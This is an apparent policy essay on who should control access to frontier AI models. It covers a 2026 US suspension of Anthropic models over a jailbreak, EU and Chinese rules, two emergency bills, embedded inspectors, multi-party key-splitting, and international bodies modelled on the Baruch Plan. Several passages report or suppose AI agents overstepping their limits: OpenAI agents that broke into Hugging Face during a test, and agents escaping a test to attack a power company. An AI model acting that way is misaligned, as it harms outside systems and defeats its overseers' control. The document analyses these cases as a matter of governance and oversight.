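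That argument supports a short suspension even on uncertain evidence, but it does not explain why the government targeted foreigners. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one can, and a foreign spy can lie about his nationality. Excluding foreigners makes some sense if the worry was foreign military intelligence, and an export law was probably the fastest tool available. But the restriction worked against domestic criminals only because Anthropic could not check nationality. If it had been able to, the directive would have left the jailbreak available to more than 300 million Americans.

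If Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same flaws, the suspension achieved very little, because attackers could switch models. If Anthropic was wrong, the suspension may have prevented serious harm. We cannot tell which from the quick reversal, since officials might have lifted the controls because Anthropic had fixed a dangerous problem or because the problem had never been dangerous.

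Critics object mainly to the procedure. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar, but it objects that one president can restrict a model in secret, without Congress or the courts. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

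The Center warns that secrecy would allow officials to name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and give it the newest model while the Democrats had to wait. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but under the present arrangement the Democrats might not find out if it happened. Adam Conner wrote both the Center's article and the Lawfare article on the framework's open questions, so they are not independent criticisms. But the coalition that wrote to the White House in September included groups from both the right and the left.

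Critics also suspect that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which it had already designated a supply chain risk. The suspicion is reasonable, because a judge later found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company in that dispute. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against this suspicion, because it suggests that officials were worried about hacking abilities in general. Anthropic may have received an order rather than a request because its model was already public and OpenAI's was not, or because the administration disliked Anthropic. Publishing the administration's reasons would help show which explanation is right.

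Urgency can excuse skipping a hearing on the first day. When there is no time to hear the other side, a US federal judge may grant an emergency order at once, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason. The June controls lasted 18 days, and no judge had to approve them. Urgency was an even weaker excuse by August, since officials had spent two months writing a framework and could have published it when they finished.

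### The European Union and China

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained powers under the AI Act, a public law, to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. The White House's deadline for its framework, which is unpublished, was one day earlier.

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses a systemic risk, and the model's developer must notify the European Commission. The Commission can demand documents, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

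The EU's threshold is easy to check but a poor measure of danger, because a model trained with less computing power might be much better at finding software flaws than one trained with more. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models will increasingly fall below the threshold, though the Commission can also designate models below it. The American threshold measures hacking ability directly, which is much closer to what matters, but only people with a security clearance can know what it is.

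If the European Commission's powers had already begun in June and it had wanted to stop Fable 5, it would have had to give Anthropic the exact grounds for its decision. It would normally have had to give the company at least ten working days to respond first, though it could have skipped this step in an emergency. Anthropic could then have challenged the decision in the EU's courts. The EU procedure is clearly better than the American one on giving reasons and allowing review.

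The EU does less well on whether the officials in charge can be removed. Voters do not elect the commissioners directly, and the European Parliament can dismiss them only as a group, by a two-thirds majority. The Commission has had these powers for only about four months, so it is too early to tell whether it will use them well or quickly enough.

The European Commission can keep an AI model off the European market, but it cannot make an American company supply one to a European hospital if the US government forbids it.

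China's government controls which models the public may use. A company that offers the Chinese public an AI service that could influence public opinion must first pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules are published, but they largely concern political content, and neither voters nor independent courts can correct the officials who apply them.

In 2026 there were also reports that Chinese officials were discussing limits on exporting the country's best models. China had already added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports in 2020, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok's US business. Limits on AI models would affect much of the world, because Chinese developers make the leading open-weight models for hacking. A hospital that had lost access to American models could keep using the Chinese weights it had already downloaded, but might not get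 the next version. Attackers abroad might not get it either, so the limits could also slow proliferation.

### Countries that lost access

The US directive showed foreign governments how quickly they could lose a tool that their companies and public services used. Anthropic had just expanded Project Glasswing to organizations in more than 15 countries. Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, on June 17, while both models were still unavailable. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined them. The other governments could urge Trump to restore access, but even as allies they had no legal right to it.

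Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If companies add them, the next directive could leave Americans' access intact. That would make it less disruptive at home and therefore easier for an administration to issue, while foreigners would be no better off.

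A country can protect itself by supporting its own AI developer. This autumn, Canada's government announced a $1.6 billion investment in the Canadian AI company Cohere. "We are not waiting for the future of AI to be ..." Prime Minister Mark Carney told reporters, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. He was making a general case for the investment, so we cannot attribute it to the June directive. But governments that fear losing access have an added reason to invest in their own developers, and if enough of them succeed, restricting foreigners' access will have increased the number of holders of powerful AI.

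Such an investment probably won't produce a model as good as the American ones, because it is tiny compared with what American companies are spending. Anyone can already download a model about half a year behind the best ones in hacking ability. But Canada could gain a supplier that the US government cannot order to cut Canadians off, although Cohere would still depend on chips that the US government can restrict.

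Governments have also tried to agree on common rules. In November, Canada, France, Norway and several other countries signed a declaration called the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The promises are not binding, and the US and Chinese governments have not signed.

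The declaration would not have restored anyone's access in June, but it could help next time if early warnings reach foreign governments as well as American ones. If a Canadian agency had known about the jailbreak, it could have judged the danger for itself and told Canadian hospitals what to do while they waited.

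## Dividing the authority over access

An early warning would help Canadians prepare for the next American directive but give them no say in it. Most Americans had no say in the last one either. Anthropic decided who could use its models until the Commerce Department overruled it, and neither needed approval from a court or a legislature. Several proposals would make each body's decision depend on someone else's.

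### Two bills for emergencies

Two bipartisan bills introduced in the US House of Representatives in late July 2026 would let the government restrict a frontier model in an emergency. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte wrote the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wrote the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of commerce | Secretary of homeland security |
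| When | A catastrophe is imminent | A model has already caused great harm, hidden its actions or escaped control |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No expiry date |
| First appeal | A hearing at which the secretary must justify the order | A request to the secretary to reconsider |
| Court review | Federal district court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit | D.C. Circuit |
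| Largest daily fine | $10 million | $20 million |

The FRONTIER Act would give the power to Howard Lutnick, the official who signed the June letter to Anthropic. Had it been law then, he would have had to describe the danger "with reasonable particularity", state what would lead him to lift the order, and name any repair that would solve the problem. He could still have acted on the first day, but would have had to explain in writing why the danger left no time to hear from the company first.

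Anthropic could then have demanded a hearing. Its claim that other public models could find the same flaws would have mattered legally. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a model's help with a weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". Lutnick would also have had to show a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

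The deadlines in the FRONTIER Act work against a secretary who stalls. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, and he can replace it with a final order only if he decides any hearing the developer has requested before then. He cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, delay helps the government, because if the secretary does not answer a company's request within five days, the request fails and the order continues.

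Even so, 45 days is more than twice as long as the June controls lasted, and the secretary decides the outcome of the hearing himself. A company might not get an independent ruling until after its business had suffered.

The FRONTIER Act has other gaps. Trahan's office says federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe only through the Act. But Lutnick's letter relied on a different ground, the risk of exports to foreign military intelligence, and a later secretary could use it again. The Center for American Progress would close this gap by requiring disclosure and access to the courts whichever law the government uses. The bill also allows orders that cover only certain "categories of persons", so officials could again shut out foreigners. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so it would do little about a government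 that misuses a model itself.

The AI Kill Switch Act covers a narrower danger, that of a model acting against its developer's intentions. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the developer would carry out the order itself, and Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers. The bill probably would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, because it excludes incidents during structured testing. It would not have authorized the June directive either, because officials feared what users might do with a jailbreak and no incident had yet occurred.

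After an incident, however, the secretary could order a company to suspend particular accounts that the department considers likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. The order would have to be proportionate, and the company would have to notify affected users where practicable. But only the company could appeal, so a newspaper or campaign group that lost its account would depend on the company to challenge the order.

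Adam Thierer, who opposes government ownership of AI, told Reason for *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials were far more likely to misuse such a power than to stop an attack with it. An expiry date would partly address this concern, so its absence from the AI Kill Switch Act matters. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI developers, has the opposite worry about the FRONTIER Act, which it supports. It wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Both objections concern the threshold for intervention. Lowering it would let officials act before it was too late, but would also give them more excuses to interfere.

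The FRONTIER Act would greatly improve on the present arrangement on three of the five tests: a public rule, written reasons and access to the courts. It would add little to removability, because voters could still remove the secretary only by replacing the president. It does worst on regard for outsiders. Neither bill would help the regional hospital that both companies turned down, because the bills cover taking a model away but not who should get one.

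### Overriding the president

The Center for American Progress also suggests that Congress might override a president's restriction. This would be hard, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law. The president can veto that law, and overcoming the veto takes two thirds of each chamber. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of two thirds.

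A restriction that expires automatically avoids this problem, because the president then needs Congress to continue it. But a real danger may outlast the order while Congress argues. As a compromise, the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary renew a final order every 90 days if he makes a new finding each time. A stricter version could allow one renewal and require a congressional vote for any after that.

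Neither bill is close to becoming law. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lieu wanted his bill to pass this year, but it was still in committee in late August. Congress had three weeks left after Thanksgiving and still had to settle government funding and the annual defense bill (Aspen Public Radio, 2026, *Colorado congressional members make a last push in lame duck session*). Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January expire and must be reintroduced.

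Democrats will control both chambers in that Congress, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would leave stricter state laws in place and require audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. But Trump could veto it. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need many Republicans to join them.

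Passing a law would also not be enough, because agencies would still have to write the rules and find the expertise to enforce them. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to require new legislation before an agency can license AI models, but they warn that agencies may then write rules too slowly to keep up with the technology. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write its main rules, about as long as open-weight models now take to match the leading models at hacking. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) therefore want governments to hire experts and set up secure testing before they are needed, and to spend almost without limit on both. That is an extravagant way to put it, but the government's testing center has a budget of only about $10 million. Judges who review emergency orders also need evidence from independent experts who understand the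 model.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Such evidence could come from *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to using them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who tests a finished model for a few weeks cannot see how the company uses it internally. This is a serious gap, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

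Other industries have long had inspectors of this kind. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept its own staff at power plants since the late 1970s, and it moves them after at most seven years so that they don't get too close to the people they inspect. But on-site inspectors can still miss problems. In 2012 JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on trades in London while dozens of federal examiners worked inside the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had kept important information from them.

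The FRONTIER Act would make inspection a legal duty for the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years. Each would have to hire a *verifier*, an organization licensed by the government to judge whether the company controls catastrophic risks adequately. The verifier could demand unredacted records and question staff. It would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so that the company could not soften it first. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

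The bill's weak point is that each company would choose and pay its own verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the top ratings proved worthless. The bill requires verifiers to certify that they have no conflicts of interest and lets the government license them. But it also protects them from nearly all lawsuits, so a lenient verifier would risk little beyond its license. Companies would also have up to a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one got its license.

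Inspection mainly lowers the risk of accidents and of secret misuse by a company. It also gives the public some of the information it needs to hold the company to account, since developers would have to publish a redacted version of each report. An inspector cannot overturn a refusal of access, and voters cannot remove the inspector's employer. Inspectors at the companies would also not see what a government did with its own copy of a model.

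### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord that includes outside auditors. On December 3, his AI task force met representatives of the companies to set dates. According to CNA (2026), each company promised to have its own staff and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models by December 31. The companies are also to announce by then how they will check that models do not get into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review its compliance.

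These measures address the kind of failure that led to the attack on Hugging Face. They do not cover who gets access to a model or provide an auditor for the government.

A promise of this kind has little force once keeping it becomes expensive. A company that hires no auditor by December 31 will face some embarrassment but no fine, and an injured outsider cannot sue to enforce the accord. Auditors get only the access that the company chooses to give them. Companies that did not sign, including every Chinese developer of open-weight models, have no obligations under the accord. The accord also depends on the government being willing to complain about a breach, so a company on good terms with the president has less to fear.

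The promise still has some value. Auditors could start in weeks, while a statute may take years. Investors and customers will notice if one of six companies refuses to name its auditor. A company that falsely tells the public it has met the standards may also break existing laws against deceiving customers or shareholders. Congress could later write whatever works into law.

### Requiring more than one approval

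Auditors usually find abuse after it has begun. *Multi-party authorization* is meant to prevent it by requiring two or more bodies to approve an action. From 1959 to 1963, for example, Britain had 60 American Thor missiles with nuclear warheads. A British officer held one key and an American officer held the other, so neither government could launch the missiles alone.

For AI, the action could be lifting a model's safeguards. In a hypothetical case, a company has a model that can break into industrial equipment, and it shares the power to approve unrestricted use with a cybersecurity agency and a court. One Friday night, attackers take over the controllers of a city's water pumps. The city asks for help, and the agency wants to use the model to find the flaw and shut the attackers out. The company agrees within an hour, but the judge on duty doesn't understand the request and postpones it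 until Monday. Engineers can start that night if two approvals are enough, but a rule requiring all three would leave the city without safe water for the weekend.

A month later the agency asks to use the model on the phone of an opposition leader, whom it describes as a suspected foreign agent. The company has a large contract with the agency and asks no questions, but the judge refuses. This time the opposition leader is protected only if the model can't be used without approval from all three.

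In a hypothetical example of the trade-off, each body judges requests independently. It approves 10 percent of abusive requests, and it approves 90 percent of urgent defensive ones in time.

| Rule | Abusive requests that pass | Urgent defenses that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 10% | 90% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 72.9% |

Requiring approval from two of three bodies stops more abusive requests and blocks fewer urgent defenses than trusting one body. Requiring all three stops another 27 of every 1,000 abusive requests but also blocks another 243 of every 1,000 urgent defenses. If the two kinds of request are equally common, requiring all three is worth it only if an abuse does more than nine times as much harm as a blocked defense. That could easily be true if the abuse might end in someone seizing power permanently.

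The figures change if the company always follows the agency. A two-of-three rule then lets through 10 percent of abusive requests, the same as if the agency decided alone, because it controls two votes. Requiring all three to approve lets through only 1 percent, because the court still decides independently. A majority rule is therefore much more sensitive to pressure on one member.

The example also suggests a better rule than either: two approvals could be enough when the owner of the target system has requested the work, and all three could be required otherwise. The city asked for help with its own pumps, while nobody asked the agency to look into the opposition leader's phone. Emergency permission could also expire after 72 hours unless the third body confirmed it. Similarly, American surveillance law lets the attorney general approve emergency wiretaps of suspected foreign agents but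 requires an application to a special court within seven days. That court has approved the great majority of applications, usually after hearing only the government, so having a judge does not guarantee a serious review.

Safeguards on access don't work if the company can switch them off by itself. Cryptographers can split the key that unlocks a file, such as a model's weights, so that no single party has it. In the simplest version, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each of three parties knows one other point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and find the key, but one party alone can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Once two parties have unlocked the weights, the people who run the computer may be able to copy them, so the hardware needs protection too. Giving each party its own copy of the weights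 would be worse, because a thief could then steal them from any of the three.

Shared approval includes independent review if the court is more than a formality. It also requires the agency to give someone a reason. But a public rule would still have to come from a legislature, and people in other countries have no say unless one of the approving bodies represents them.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, governments considered giving an international body control of the atomic bomb. That March, the US State Department published a plan by a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and advisers led by David Lilienthal, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The *Acheson-Lilienthal report* rejected a system in which countries kept their own atomic plants and inspectors watched for misuse. The same plants could serve peaceful and military purposes, so inspectors would have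 had to guess at each country's intentions.

The report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants itself. Inspectors would no longer have to judge what a plant was for, because any enrichment plant outside the authority would be a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the other countries would have plants too, and they would have time to respond before it could build many bombs.

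Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to present the plan at the United Nations, added swift punishment for violators in June and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the new system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban and the destruction of all existing bombs first, and refused to give up the veto. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan by ten to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further.

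The order of the steps was an obstacle. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its own program and admit foreign inspectors for years while the United States still had the bomb. It also expected to lose most votes in an authority whose members mostly sided with Washington. The Americans would not give up their bombs on a promise they couldn't check. Baruch's demand about the veto made it easier for the Soviets to refuse, as did the two atomic tests the United States held in the Pacific that July. But Stalin already had a bomb program under way, with help from spies, and he may never have intended to accept any plan that ended it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

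### Proposals for an international AI body

The *Multinational AGI Consortium*, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, uses much the same logic as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced general-purpose AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else, leave narrower AI systems alone and share the benefits. If it worked, it would end the race, but whoever took over the consortium would have no rival. The proposal sets aside whether governments could agree to the ban, the step at which the Baruch Plan failed.

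*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes a looser precedent. The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. Each partner got a share of the system. The American member started with 61 percent of the votes but needed some support from other members for important decisions. An Intelsat for AI could give Canada a formal say the next time a model is suspended, which it lacked in June. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat until 1991 and set up a rival network in 1971. If China did the same with AI, the project would protect America's allies from the United States but would not slow the AI race.

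Nick Bostrom proposes keeping AI development in companies. Under his 2025 *Open Global Investment* model, people and governments everywhere could buy shares in the leading developers, and their investments would be protected from seizure. The companies would have stricter internal governance and follow safety rules set by their government. Bostrom calls the model very imperfect but thinks it is more practical than an international project, especially if time is short.

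Anthropic's stock market listing in November shows the appeal and limits of shared ownership. A nurse in Toronto may now be able to own a small part of the company whose models she lost in June. But shareholders vote in proportion to what they own, so a rich investor has far more say than a hospital in a poor country. And the June directive would have bound Anthropic even if Canadians had owned half of it, because the state where a company operates can still control access, whoever owns the shares.

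An international body could do well on regard for outsiders, since more of the people who bear the risk would have a government among its members. Removability would be the hardest standard for it to meet, because citizens would vote only for the governments that appoint the delegates who supervise its director, and citizens of dictatorships would have even less influence. A treaty could require published rules and let refused applicants appeal to a tribunal, though powerful members might ignore its rulings.

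### Guarding the body and getting rivals to join

Any shared project would also need somewhere to keep its weights. If they were in the United States, a president could send troops to the building. A small neutral country would be less tempted to seize them but less able to stop someone else from doing so. Spreading them across countries, as Acheson-Lilienthal proposed for plants, would work badly because a copy in each of five countries would give thieves five targets. A divided key would keep the weights locked unless several members agreed, but it would also let members block one another in an emergency, as the judge could in the water example.

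Rivals would join only if they could check each other. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined how inspectors have verified limits on nuclear weapons and found no known major failure in the strongest systems, though a perfectly hidden violation would not appear in the record. Weaker systems repeatedly missed secret sites. Baker thinks states could verify limits on large-scale AI training about as well, and at similar or lower inspection cost, if engineers first develop ways to check chips without exposing the owners' secrets. Such inspections would help enforce a ban on rival projects, but they would not reveal how a government was using a model it had already trained.

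Baker also notes that all of the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones, so a modest start may be worth more than it seems. Axios reported that the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents on September 25, 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, along with regular talks that it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The next exchange was due by November.

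The channel does not divide authority over access, because neither government gave the other any say over its models. It could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could tell Beijing that it was an accident, and Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a similar direct line in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but they did not let each other's inspectors into their missile bases until 1988.
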